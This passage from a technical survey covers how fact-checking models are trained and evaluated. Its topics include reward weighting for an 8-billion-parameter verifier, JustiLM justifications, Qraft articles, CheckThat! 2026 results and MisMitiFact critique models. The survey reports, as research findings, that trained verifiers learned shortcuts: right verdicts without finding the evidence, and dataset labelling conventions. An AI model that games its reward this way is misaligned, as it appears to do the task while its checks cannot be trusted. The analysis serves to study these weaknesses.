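An attempt with three or fewer tool calls gets no bonus, so the model gains nothing extra by stopping early. For longer attempts, let t be the number of calls and t_min the lowest number among the correct attempts that used more than three. Then

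w = min(1, 2^(−⌊(t − t_min)/2⌋))

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The bonus halves with every two calls beyond t_min. If no correct attempt used more than three calls, w is 0 for all of them.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the rough-sleeping claim, and t_min is 5. With a well-formed output and the maximum R_tool, the rewards would be:

- Correct after 5 calls: 1 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 1.20.
- Correct after 9 calls: w is 1/4, so the reward is about 1.09.
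- Correct after 3 calls: 1.05.
- Wrong after 5 calls: 0.20, because the formula doesn't limit the bonus to correct attempts.

The verdict dominates, and a correct attempt always earns more than a wrong one.

#### Weighting the labels

Training uses an attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the other attempts at the same claim:

A = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

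Wang and colleagues multiply each attempt's advantage by a weight that depends on the claim's label. The weight is 1 for "supported" and "refuted", 1.2 for "conflicting evidence" and 1.5 for "not enough information". For example, if only the verdict is rewarded and two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Before weighting, a correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If the right verdict is "not enough information", these become 2.60 and −0.87, so training on the claim changes the model more.

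Only 556 of the 7,483 claims have that label, and none come from QuanTemp++, which doesn't use it. Without the weights, the advantages for these claims shrank towards zero during training.

### What happened with a plain verdict reward

To find out which parts mattered, the team trained versions of the model without the label weights, the tool bonus or both. They tested these on new claims from the training datasets and on ClaimPlus, a set of 160 recent fact-checked claims that the model had not trained on. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent.

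| Training | QuanTemp++ | AVeriTeC | ClaimPlus (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 57.97 | 46.49 | 53.82 |
| Plain verdict reward | 68.90 | 37.80 | 35.84 |
| Verdict reward and label weights | 82.91 | 41.37 | 40.88 |
| Verdict reward and tool bonus | 82.57 | 40.68 | 45.13 |
| Full method | 84.93 | 52.20 | 62.17 |

The plain reward cut the model's macro-F1 on ClaimPlus from 53.82 to 35.84 per cent and its accuracy from 62.50 to 52.50 per cent. On AVeriTeC, accuracy rose from 66.20 to 71.60 per cent while macro-F1 fell, which suggests that the model became better at common verdicts and worse at rare ones. A reward that counts every claim equally encourages this because most of the reward comes from common verdicts.

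The full method's gain on ClaimPlus is less certain than it looks in the table. Each row comes from a single training run, and the improvement depends on a few answers. The published recall figures imply that only about 13 of the 160 claims have the label "not enough information". F1 for that label rose from 34.54 to 66.78 per cent between the demonstration stage and the full method, which accounts for nearly all of the rise in macro-F1 from 53.82 to 62.17. The harm from the plain reward is better supported, because the 10-point drop in accuracy amounts to 16 claims.

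### Better checking or learned rating conventions?

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with its own web search. GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The table compares its accuracy with OpenFC's.

| Test set | OpenFC | GPT-5.4 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| QuanTemp++ (training distribution) | 86.93% | 65.21% |
| SciFact (training distribution) | 89.89% | 79.26% |
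| AVeriTeC (training distribution) | 75.40% | 77.00% |
| ClaimPlus (unseen) | 65.63% | 66.88% |
| Climate-FEVER (unseen) | 47.17% | 45.60% |
| HealthFC (unseen) | 57.33% | 55.87% |

OpenFC led GPT-5.4 by almost 22 points on QuanTemp++ but trailed by only two claims on ClaimPlus. The two models were nearly level on average over the three unseen sets, at 56.7 and 56.1 per cent. That is still a good result for a model with 8 billion parameters. It may understate OpenFC's ability, because GPT-5.4 did not use the search tools that block fact-checking sites. On ClaimPlus, GPT-5.4 identified every supported claim and never used that label wrongly, which might mean it had found some of the published verdicts.

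OpenFC's lead on QuanTemp++ may have been so large partly because it learned how that dataset's labels are assigned. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but several of the published results suggest it.

The clearest sign is the "conflicting" label. GPT-5.4 correctly identified 9.3 per cent of the QuanTemp++ claims with this label, and OpenFC identified 67.7 per cent. OpenFC's instructions reserve the label for cases where credible sources disagree about the core of a claim, but V and colleagues describe conflicting claims as ones that may be partly true and partly false. For example, the invented councillor said that Northfield had opened ten libraries and abolished late fees, when the fees still existed. The sources agree, so a verifier that follows the instructions should answer "refuted". But if the fact-checker had rated the claim "half true", QuanTemp++ might well label it "conflicting".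 A model can learn this labelling convention from thousands of rewards without becoming better at finding evidence. OpenFC identified only 17.8 per cent of the "conflicting" claims in ClaimPlus, where the label covers claims that fact-checkers called misleading.

Results for much simpler models also suggest that a model can gain many points by learning a dataset's patterns. V and colleagues trained RoBERTa on QuanTemp++ claims without evidence, and it was right 63.2 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent for always giving the most common answer. It came within about 2 points of GPT-5.4 with web search, although it could use only the wording of the claims and patterns in the labels. Even with the fact-checker's own explanation, RoBERTa reached only 69.7 per cent. OpenFC scored 17 points more without that explanation, but this comparison is weaker evidence because OpenFC is also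 a far more capable model.

Learned conventions are unlikely to explain the whole gain. The full method was more accurate than the demonstration stage on all three unseen sets. Its searches also improved, with the share of QuanTemp++ queries that exactly repeated an earlier one falling from 8.27 to 0.19 per cent.

Giving GPT-5.4 the dataset's label definitions and a few dozen rated examples could separate the two effects. If its score rose sharply, much of OpenFC's lead would be due to labeling conventions. Someone who wants to predict a publisher's rating needs those conventions, but they could mislead a reader who takes "refuted" to mean "untrue".

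### Why a right verdict can hide a bad check

Suppose three attempts at the rough-sleeping claim all end in "refuted". The first finds the census figure of 7,636 rough sleepers. The second finds nothing useful and guesses the most common verdict. The third mistakes 7,636 for the total number of homeless people. Each attempt gets the full outcome reward of 1, so training makes all three more likely, including the guess and the misreading.

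How often a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this is rare in mathematics problems, because there are so many possible wrong answers, but frequent when models choose the better of two responses. When models chose the wrong response, their critiques were almost always wrong too. Choosing among four verdicts is much more like choosing between two responses than solving a mathematics problem. If these results hold for fact-checking, a wrong verdict is good evidence that the check was bad, but a right verdict is only weak evidence that it was good.

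*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap on claims about Wikipedia content for which annotators had marked the necessary evidence. After reinforcement learning, a model with 3 billion parameters gave the right label for 61.2 per cent of the test claims from one dataset, but it also found all the required evidence for only 36.3 per cent. The gap is large, though some of the other correct answers may have rested on good evidence that the annotators hadn't marked.

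He and colleagues responded by making the reward for the label depend on how much of the marked evidence the model finds. For claims that the evidence supports or refutes, the model earns the full label reward only if it finds all the marked evidence. It earns half the reward if it finds more than half of the evidence, and nothing otherwise. In one model trained without this rule, the share of attempts that found all the evidence fell sharply after about 60 training steps, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned a shortcut.

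### Rewarding the steps as well

A process reward gives credit for intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, used such rewards to train a verifier called ProFact. It first writes questions about the claim, then searches for answers in a fixed collection of documents, and finally gives a verdict. AVeriTeC's annotators had recorded their own questions and answers, so a program can score each stage:

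- Questions: how closely the model's questions match the annotators' questions.
- Answers: how closely its question-and-answer pairs match theirs.
- Verdict: 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

The team also trained ProFact with only the verdict reward. With Qwen3-8B as the starting model, accuracy was 70.28 per cent with process rewards and 64.20 per cent without them. The AVeriTeC score, which counts a verdict only if the evidence is also good enough, was 46.40 with them and 35.40 without. Both measures were also higher with process rewards for the three other starting models.

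This is a strong reply to the worry about sound checking, though the accuracy figures are more convincing than the AVeriTeC score. The process rewards and the score both depend on similarity to the annotators' evidence, so training on the rewards should raise the score. The rewards also measure similarity largely by shared words, so a good question worded differently from the annotators' may receive a low reward.

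The larger obstacle is that Yang and colleagues needed annotators' questions and answers for every training claim, when the main reason to train on fact-checks is to avoid that kind of work. Some evidence suggests that process rewards can work without such annotation. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports a score of 57.73 with a reward for the outcome alone, and 61.40 with process rewards that compared the model's evidence with a reference set. Replacing that comparison with an automatic check that needed no reference evidence gave 60.18, keeping about two thirds of the gain. That experiment concerned multi-step reasoning in general, so the result might not carry over to fact-checking.

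Fact-check articles could also provide rough process labels. A program could reward a verifier for finding the sources the journalist cited, like those in WatClaimCheck, or for running searches like the ones GPT-3.5 wrote for QuanTemp++. These labels would be weak too, because an article lists only the sources the journalist chose to cite, and a verifier might reach the same finding by another equally sound method.

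## Training models to write justifications

The journalist's own explanation is the obvious target for training a model to write justifications. But the journalist wrote it after seeing everything found in the investigation, and the model usually gets only part of that material.

### From ruling paragraph to target text

Many fact-check articles end with a paragraph headed "Our ruling" or "Our rating", which sums up the evidence and gives the verdict. For *JustiLM*, Zeng and Gao (2024) searched for these cue phrases and extracted the paragraph that followed. In one article, a journalist checked the politician Kathleen Falk's claim that Wisconsin women facing pay discrimination couldn't "do something about it" under a Republican bill. The ruling paragraph explains that the bill would remove only one of four legal options, and rates her statement false. In the training record, the input is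 Falk's claim with passages from the documents the journalist cited, and the target is the ruling paragraph.

The loss is the verifier's cross-entropy loss applied to one word (or part of a word) at a time:

loss = −Σ log p(yₖ | c, E, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Here yₖ is the k-th word of the journalist's paragraph, and the model predicts it from the claim c, the evidence E and the words before it. Every word has the same weight, so the number that refutes a claim counts no more than the "we" in "we rate this claim false".

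ROUGE-1, a common test score for generated text, has the same weakness. It is an F1 score for the words that the model's text shares with the journalist's. Suppose the journalist wrote "only 7,636 people were sleeping rough":

- "Only 7,363 people were sleeping rough" has the wrong figure but shares five of the six words, so it scores 0.83.
- "Most of the 122,494 were not on the streets" is correct but shares only "were", so it scores 0.13.

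Searching for cue phrases also narrows the range of publishers. Zeng and Gao started from WatClaimCheck and kept only the 6,951 claims (about a fifth) for which they could find a ruling paragraph in the article. PolitiFact appears to have supplied 686 of their 987 test claims, judging by publisher counts for a later test set that reuses them, so a model trained on this data mostly learns how PolitiFact writes.

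### PUBHEALTH

In *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, Kotonya and Toni (2020) built PUBHEALTH, a dataset of 11,832 claims from eight websites. The text that serves as the explanation varies by site. Xu and colleagues later used the dataset in their work on critique models.

| Source | Claims | Text used as the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 2,433 | comments on the ruling |
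| Health News Review | 2,403 | summary of its reliability judgement |
| Snopes | 2,142 | "what's true / what's false" summary or concluding paragraph |
| Associated Press | 2,132 | opening paragraph |
| Reuters | 1,971 | opening paragraph |
| TruthOrFiction | 496 | summarising paragraph |
| Full Fact | 168 | conclusions |
| FactCheck.org | 87 | summarising paragraph |

Only 45 per cent of the claims come from fact-checking organisations. Another 35 per cent are headlines from the Associated Press and Reuters, which Kotonya and Toni assumed to be true. The "explanation" for each of these is the start of the news story. For the headline "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths", the explanation describes a man telling lawmakers that he had lost his wife and son to the tainted drug. That adds detail but doesn't explain how anyone knows the headline is true.

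Kotonya and Toni reduced 141 original ratings to four labels: true, false, mixture and unproven. They also converted star ratings, changing up to two stars to "false" and three to "mixture". The star ratings probably come from Health News Review, which assessed the quality of health reporting. The headline "FDA allows marketing of cooling cap to reduce hair loss during chemotherapy" is labelled "mixture", although the American regulator had allowed it. A three-star review of the news story would explain that label.

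#### What the evidence field holds

PUBHEALTH's evidence is the fact-check article itself, though some later papers describe it as the documents the article cites. In the original paper, Kotonya and Toni scraped the full text of each fact-check or news article, and their models took evidence sentences from that text. They separately collected links to the journalists' sources and scraped the ones they could open.

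The column names probably caused the confusion. In the dataset's GitHub description (2020), the article text is the "main evidence text", and the cited sources and their links are in separate columns. In a sample record about expired pancake mix on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the main text is the fact-checker's article, and the listed sources include a forensic medicine paper and a newspaper advice column. Anyone using the released files therefore has to follow the links to get premise evidence.

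#### Learning the format of an explanation

Kotonya and Toni trained a summarisation model to write the explanation from the article. The model scored 32.3 per cent on ROUGE-1, compared with 29.0 per cent for copying the article's first three sentences.

One of its outputs shows how a model can pick up a format without the reasoning behind it. The false claim was that, under Obamacare, Medicare would cover hospital patients aged 76 and older only if their primary care physician had admitted them. A version of the model trained on other topics used Snopes's two headings, but it put the statement that no rule set an upper age limit on Medicare coverage under "What's false", which literally means that there is a limit.

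Five annotators also looked for contradictions within the explanations of 25 claims. They found none in 65.6 per cent of the journalists' explanations and 59.3 per cent of those from the model trained on health claims. The low figure for journalists is probably due more to the test than to their writing, since the annotators often disagreed with one another.

### JustiLM: learning from the article without reading it at test time

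A model that summarises fact-check articles can't explain a new claim, because nobody has written an article about it yet. Zeng and Gao instead designed JustiLM to write justifications from the documents that fact-check articles cite. They used the articles themselves only during training.

Zeng and Gao's dataset, ExClaim, has 5,964 training claims and 987 test claims. They split the documents cited for all the claims into 957,949 passages of up to 100 words. JustiLM has two parts, both taken from Atlas, a model with about 3 billion parameters. A retriever finds 20 passages for each claim, and a language model (the writer) produces the justification from them. They trained the system on just 30 randomly chosen claims, and repeated the experiment three times with different samples.

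#### The training objectives

Zeng and Gao tested four losses that use the article, in addition to the ordinary loss on the ruling paragraph. They usually combined one for the retriever with one for the writer. The retriever uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

- **Retriever, whole article:** this loss is the squared distance between the article's average embedding and the embeddings of the retrieved passages. Reducing it favours passages that resemble the article.
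- **Retriever, by passage:** each retrieved passage is paired with the most similar part of the article. The retriever learns to rank a passage higher if it helps the writer predict that part.
- **Writer, whole article:** the writer predicts the ruling paragraph twice, once from the retrieved passages D and once from the article z. The loss is the average of (p(t | c, D) − p(t | c, z))² over every possible word t at each position.
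- **Writer, by passage:** the writer learns to give each retrieved passage about as much attention as it gives the most similar part of the article.

The whole-article loss can train the writer to produce numbers that aren't in its input. Suppose the writer assigns "7,636" a probability of 0.8 when given the article, but only 0.05 when given passages that don't contain the figure. That word adds the squared difference, 0.75² or about 0.56, to the sum before averaging. Training reduces the difference by raising the probability of "7,636" when the passages don't contain it.

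#### Results

Zeng and Gao compared JustiLM with Atlas and with larger models given a few examples in their instructions. The table also includes the model from Kotonya and Toni's study, which Zeng and Gao retrained on 5,000 ExClaim articles and tested on retrieved documents. "Agreement" measures how far the model's text and the journalist's justification support each other's statements. "Style" is the MAUVE score, which compares the distribution of the model's texts with that of the journalists' texts. Higher is better for every score.

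| Model | ROUGE-1 | Agreement | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentences of four retrieved documents | 22.7 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 31.5 | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4 | 39.7 | 25.0 | 14.7 |
| Atlas, 30 examples | 31.9 | 13.8 | 25.5 |
| JustiLM, 30 examples | 36.7 | 14.8 | 33.0 |
| Kotonya and Toni's model, 5,000 examples | 47.2 | 35.8 | 10.1 |

Training with the articles clearly made the output more like a journalist's. Compared with Atlas, JustiLM gained 4.8 points on ROUGE-1 and 7.5 on style. But it gained only 1.0 on agreement, about as much as Atlas's score varied between runs. GPT-4's justifications agreed with the journalists' much more often but sounded less like them. These models are old now, but the comparison still shows that style and content can improve separately.

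The last row weakens Zeng and Gao's case against training on article summaries. The retrained model's agreement fell from 50.7 to 35.8 when it was given retrieved documents instead of articles, but it still scored far above JustiLM on both ROUGE-1 and agreement. It also had more than 160 times as many training examples, so this comparison can't show which method is better. But it suggests that a few thousand ordinary examples may help more than a clever way of using 30.

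The article losses helped the writer more than they helped the retriever. Training the writer with only the passage-level loss gave a ROUGE-1 of 37.0, slightly above the combination in the table. JustiLM also performed fairly well on 348 newer claims, with a ROUGE-1 of 35.6, although its style score fell to 16.8. Zeng and Gao did not ask professional fact-checkers to assess the justifications.

### Writing whole articles

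A ruling paragraph leaves out much of what readers need, such as where the claim came from and what it might mean. For *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2026) interviewed four fact-checkers about what an article should include, then built Qraft, a system that writes such articles.

Qraft takes the claim, the verdict and the evidence documents as input. It uses three language-model agents with different instructions. A planner extracts relevant facts and makes an outline, and a writer turns it into a draft. An editor then sends the writer ten questions about the draft and lists changes, in up to five rounds. Each article costs about six cents to generate.

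Qraft relies on prompting rather than training on journalists' articles. The two comparison systems that did learn from such articles were PRIMERA, a summarisation model that Sahnan and colleagues trained on 5,964 articles, and JustiLM, which they adapted using 30. An automatic judge gave both systems between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 5 on every quality it rated, below the scores for copying the sentences most similar to the claim. Both use much older and smaller language models than Qraft does, so their low scores don't show that training on articles is useless.

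#### What professional fact-checkers thought

Sahnan and colleagues then asked professional fact-checkers to rate articles on 12 claims about climate change, without telling them which ones a person had written. The scores are out of 5.

| Writer | Easy to understand | Presentation of evidence | Publishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional fact-checker | 4.66 | 4.79 | 4.83 |
| Qraft | 4.16 | 3.45 | 3.25 |
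| GPT-4o mini, one prompt | 3.91 | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| Storm, a system for Wikipedia-style articles | 3.50 | 3.29 | 2.00 |

The fact-checkers rated Qraft's articles well below the professional ones, and barely above those from a single prompt. They complained mainly that Qraft presented relevant facts without building an argument from them. One article gave the amount of carbon dioxide released by burning fossil fuels, but never explained how this showed that much of the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was not natural, as the claim had said. They also said a complete draft would not save them much time.

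Twelve claims on one topic are a small sample. Qraft also used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the gap may well be smaller today. The automatic judge's scores would not have revealed the gap, since Qraft received 4.56 for presenting evidence on a larger set of claims.

#### CheckThat! 2026

Writing fact-check articles became a public competition in 2026, as Task 3 of CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks on automated fact-checking. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which each system gets a claim, its verdict and the fact-checker's source documents, and has to write an article with citations. The organisers supplied about 26,000 training examples and 3,300 validation examples from WatClaimCheck. The final test set had 1,158 claims, from ExClaim and a set of ambiguous Snopes claims.

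The overall score is the mean of four measures, which Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026) define in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*:

- **Entailment:** how far passages in the generated article and the journalist's article support one another, as scored by a language model.
- **Citation recall:** the share of cited sentences that their sources support.
- **Citation precision:** a stricter version in which every source cited for a sentence must also be necessary.
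- **Coverage:** the share of the supplied documents that the article cites.

Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, give the official results. The table shows six of the 12 rows.

| Rank and team | Mean | Entailment | Citation recall | Citation precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsider | 0.546 | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 |
| 2. UTS | 0.484 | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 |
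| 3. DS GT CheckThat | 0.428 | 0.295 | 0.276 | 0.240 | 0.902 |
| 5. UCPH RMT | 0.419 | 0.364 | 0.174 | 0.144 | 0.993 |
| 8. SourceMinds | 0.329 | 0.245 | 0.339 | 0.337 | 0.394 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.272 | 0.298 | 0.240 | 0.223 | 0.329 |

Galat and Rizoiu's program, the runner-up, takes the opening and closing sentences of each article from a template. In between, it copies one sentence from each document, introduced by "According to" and the name of the website. They used a language model only to choose sentences that the scoring model was likely to accept. In small trials, scores fell when they let larger language models write the articles.

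The template's articles contain no argument, but their entailment score was the second highest in the competition. Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge that their method does not produce the prose that fact-checking needs. Hasan and colleagues' system planned and wrote an argument, but its entailment score was below the baseline. Length may be part of the reason, because they asked it for 250 to 450 words, while the journalists' articles averaged 2,105.

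The competition provides little evidence about how useful the 26,000 training examples are, because Hasan and colleagues did no training for the task and Galat and Rizoiu's final system had no trained writer.

### Does the justification follow from the evidence?

Training on journalists' explanations assumes that a model which learns to write like the journalist also learns to reason from the evidence it is given. This assumption can fail when the journalist knew something that is missing from the input, such as the content of an interview or of a page that has since disappeared. The target text still contains the missing fact, so the model learns to state it without support and would be penalized for saying that the evidence was insufficient.

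Most of the scores can't detect this problem because they compare the output with the journalist's text, not the model's evidence. The models do use their input to some extent. When Zeng and Gao trained Atlas on articles and then gave it retrieved documents, its agreement with the journalists fell from 29.7 to 12.6. A more direct test would be to give a model the evidence for a different claim. Any score that remained would come from the claim's wording and learned style. Neither Kotonya and Toni nor Zeng and Gao report such a test.

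CheckThat! separately measured how closely each team's output matched the journalist's article (entailment) and how well the evidence supported it (citation recall). Across the 11 teams, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (about −0.1). UCPH RMT had the highest entailment score and the lowest citation recall. Outsider had by far the best citations, but its entailment score was below the baseline.

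That would be strong evidence against the assumption if the citation scores were reliable, but the model that judged citations was small and gave odd results. In the simplest version of Galat and Rizoiu's system, every cited sentence was copied from its source, yet the judging model accepted only 33.5 per cent of them. Some may have been fragments or clutter from web pages, but a reliable model should still have accepted most of them.

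The fact-checkers' ratings of Qraft are more convincing, because people read the articles and identified the missing arguments. Qraft, like every system in CheckThat!, was also given the verdict in advance, which makes it easy to argue for a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. One of the fact-checkers whom Sahnan and colleagues interviewed had seen language models "make up arguments" to fit a verdict. Hasan and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling their system to report any conflict between the evidence and the verdict.

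Researchers could also edit the targets before training. A program could check each sentence of the journalist's explanation against the evidence the model will receive, and remove any sentence that the evidence does not support. This would shorten many targets, and the program would make mistakes, but the model would no longer learn to state facts missing from its evidence.

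## Training critique models on corrupted explanations

Xu and colleagues train critique models to point out errors in another model's text. The training data consists of corrupted explanations, which journalists wrote and a program then altered by inserting known errors.

Xu and colleagues' system, MisMitiFact, writes short replies to false claims. A large language model drafts a reply, three small critique models check it for errors, and the large model then revises it. Xu and colleagues require that the evidence support everything in the reply and that the reply show that every false part of the claim is false. The critique models mostly help meet the first requirement.

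### The corruption algorithm

The program starts from a claim, the evidence and the journalist's explanation.

1. Keep only false claims. (In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues also kept claims labelled "mixture".)
2. Make the correct records. Pair the unaltered explanation with a statement that its numbers are correct, another that its names are correct, and a third that it is on the topic of the claim.
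3. Use spaCy, a language-processing program, to find all the numbers and names in the explanation and the evidence.
4. Swap numbers. Replace a number *a* in the explanation with a different number *b* from the evidence. The target critique is "*b* is not correct, the correct number is *a*".
5. Swap names in the same way. The target critique is "*b* is not correct, the correct text is *a*".
6. Make at most 20 swapped explanations per claim. (The paper doesn't make clear whether numbers and names share this limit.)
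7. Change the topic. Ask Google's Gemini Pro for three rewrites that still fit the evidence but no longer address the claim. Gemini also completes a template critique, which gives the topic of the claim and the topic of the rewrite.
8. Train three copies of T5-large, a language model with 738 million parameters: one on the number records, one on the name records and one on the topic records.

In step 8, each model gets the claim, the evidence and an explanation, and learns to produce the critique. For the claim about rough sleepers, a number record looks like this:

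| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | 122,000 people sleeping rough |
| Evidence | 122,494 people were homeless, and only 7,636 of them were sleeping rough |
| Journalist's explanation | only 7,636 people were sleeping rough |
| Corrupted explanation | only 122,494 people were sleeping rough |
| Target critique | 122,494 is not correct, the correct number is 7,636 |

This is a good corruption because the wrong number is plausible. It reflects the MP's mistake of counting all homeless people as rough sleepers. To produce the target, the critique model has to detect the mismatch and find the right figure in the evidence, which is harder than labelling the sentence "false".

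The rule as described doesn't require the two numbers to measure the same kind of thing, so it could produce cruder swaps. The full evidence text also contains the percentages 57, 66 and 3, the number 208 (children sleeping rough) and the age 12. Using the 3 could give "only 3 people were sleeping rough". A model could tell that this is wrong without reading the evidence, but it would still need the evidence to correct it.

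In PUBHEALTH, the dataset of health claims that Xu and colleagues mainly used, explanations average 0.62 numbers and 1.19 names, so at least 38 per cent have no number to swap. The evidence averages 23 numbers, so an explanation with one number can often yield close to 20 corrupted versions that differ only in that number. The number model is therefore trained on far fewer distinct explanations than records.

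*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes the same problem in a study that corrupted passages to test question-answering systems. Many passages contained no number or name that the rules could change, so the study reports both the number of swaps requested and the number made. Xu and colleagues don't say how many records they corrupted.

### From critique to revised reply

MisMitiFact keeps its large model's weights fixed and trains only the three critique models. Training them took about 30 hours in total.

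In the paper's example, the large model's draft correctly put the number of people sleeping rough at only 7,636. It then added that 122,494 people were homeless, "with 66% being men". The number model returned, "66 is not correct, the correct number is 57." The other two approved the draft. A program put the three critiques into the large model's instructions, and the revised reply gave men's share of all homeless people as 57 per cent.

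The draft's error was very similar to the training errors created by swapping in numbers from the evidence. The large model had taken a real figure from the evidence, the 66 per cent of rough sleepers who are men, and attached it to the wrong group.

The revised reply also mentioned the MP's false statement that 80 per cent were women, which was absent from the draft and all the critiques. A revision can therefore improve a reply in ways unrelated to the critiques, which makes it harder to measure how much the critique models contribute.

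### How well the replies scored

Xu and colleagues tested MisMitiFact on 2,153 PUBHEALTH claims labelled "false" or "mixture" and on 307 false tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. Crowdworkers wrote the replies to the tweets, and the team used a single web page of vaccine facts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as evidence for all 307. Only the PUBHEALTH experiment therefore tests critique models trained on published explanations.

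The large model was either Vicuna 1.5 or Llama 2, both from 2023. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply for correct numbers, correct names, faithfulness to the evidence and refutation of the claim. A fifth measure, FActScore, also used GPT-4o-mini. It splits a reply into small factual statements and calculates the share that the evidence supports, with a penalty for replies containing fewer than ten statements. The overall score is the mean of the five measures, from 0 to 1.

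| System | PUBHEALTH, Vicuna | PUBHEALTH, Llama 2 | COVID-19, Vicuna | COVID-19, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MisMitiFact | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.840 | 0.804 |
| MisinfoCorrect with evidence | 0.844 | 0.813 | 0.830 | 0.751 |
| Self-Refine | 0.784 | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.806 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 0.785 | 0.806 | 0.803 | 0.658 |
| MisinfoCorrect without evidence | 0.683 | 0.605 | 0.742 | 0.649 |

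MisinfoCorrect is an earlier system for replying to vaccine misinformation. In Self-Refine, the large model criticises its own draft and then revises it. (Its five published scores for COVID-19 with Vicuna average 0.820, not the 0.828 in the paper.)

MisMitiFact did well in all four settings, but it never came first on PUBHEALTH. With Vicuna, it scored 0.838 against 0.844 for a version of MisinfoCorrect that had the evidence in its input, a gap too small on 100 claims to show which is better. Adding the evidence had raised MisinfoCorrect's score from 0.683 to 0.844, a far larger difference than any between the best systems.

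MisinfoCorrect with evidence also refuted claims better in all four settings. On PUBHEALTH with Vicuna, for example, it scored 0.777 compared with 0.716. This makes sense because a model that checks only numbers and names can't detect when a reply leaves part of the claim unanswered.

The test's design makes the results hard to interpret. Two of the five measures cover numbers and names, which two of the critique models learned to fix. The team also set aside 10 per cent of each dataset for testing but evaluated 100 claims from each. The COVID-19 dataset has only 307 claims, so 10 per cent is about 31. The paper doesn't explain where the other COVID-19 test claims came from, so some of them may have been in the training data.

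The paper also gives no score for the first drafts. Without one, readers can't tell how much the critiques improved the replies, or whether telling the large model to check its numbers would have worked as well. The team didn't compare its critique models with any trained on human-written critiques either, because neither dataset contains them. The results therefore don't show how much worse a critique model performs when it learns from automatically generated errors instead of human-written critiques.

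### Which critique models helped

Xu and colleagues also ran MisMitiFact without some of its critique models. The table gives the overall scores.

| Critique models used | PUBHEALTH, Vicuna | PUBHEALTH, Llama 2 | COVID-19, Vicuna | COVID-19, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.840 | 0.804 |
| Topic only | 0.827 | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.802 |
| Numbers and names only | 0.798 | 0.788 | 0.816 | 0.800 |

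The topic model raised the score in every setting, by 0.004 to 0.040. Adding the number and name models made much less difference, and with Llama 2 on PUBHEALTH the score was slightly higher without them. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from the topic model, the only one trained on errors written by Gemini rather than produced by swaps.

On PUBHEALTH, the number and name models together raised the score for correct numbers from 0.926 to 0.987 with Vicuna and from 0.856 to 0.889 with Llama 2. They did not raise it on COVID-19. The score for correct names barely changed in any setting. Number swaps therefore seem to have taught the model something useful where explanations contain numbers, but there is no sign that name swaps did.

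GPT-4o-mini also rated the critiques themselves from 1 to 5. Number critiques scored between 4.71 and 4.98, name critiques between 4.33 and 4.48, and topic critiques between 2.93 and 4.12. The lowest score was for topic critiques of Vicuna's replies to COVID-19 tweets. Xu and colleagues suggest that the tweets' informal language and varied topics may explain this, but topic critiques of Llama 2's replies to the same tweets scored 4.08, so something about Vicuna's drafts probably mattered too.

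The high rating for number critiques may also overstate the critique model's ability. The crowdworkers' replies average only 0.07 numbers each, or about 17 in the whole COVID-19 training split, yet the number critiques got their best ratings on this dataset. With only the topic model in use, Vicuna's COVID-19 replies already scored 0.988 for correct numbers, so a critique model that always answered "The numbers are correct" would nearly always have been right. A better test would separately count the real errors the model catches and the correct numbers it wrongly rejects.

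### The gain in speed

The main argument for small critique models is efficiency. On one machine, MisMitiFact produced 0.925 critiques per second, 5.6 times as many as Self-Refine using Llama 2 (0.165), with a model about a ninth of the size.

Much of the gain may come from shorter critiques. In the homelessness example, MisMitiFact's three sentences contain 28 tokens (words or parts of words), while Self-Refine's feedback contains 124. If those lengths are typical, MisMitiFact generated about 26 tokens per second and Self-Refine about 20. Asking Llama 2 for equally short feedback might have closed most of the gap.

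The figures also leave out drafting and revising, which both systems do with the large model. If these steps took ten seconds together, a reply would take about 11 seconds with MisMitiFact and 16 with Self-Refine, making MisMitiFact less than one and a half times as fast overall. That would still save enough time to matter to anyone answering thousands of claims, provided its critiques are as good.

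### Swaps that leave a sentence true

The algorithm treats every swap as an error. Suppose an explanation says that the FDA never approved a treatment, and the evidence also uses the regulator's full name. Swapping one for the other doesn't change the meaning, but the target critique will still label "Food and Drug Administration" incorrect. Similarly, replacing 7,000 with 208 in "more than 7,000 people were sleeping rough" leaves the sentence true, though much less informative.

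Xu and colleagues don't report how often this happens. The best available estimates come from research on summaries, where programs have long altered correct sentences to train models that check summaries. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) put the label accuracy of one such method, Falsesum, at 83.5 per cent, based on an earlier human evaluation, which means about one label in six is wrong.

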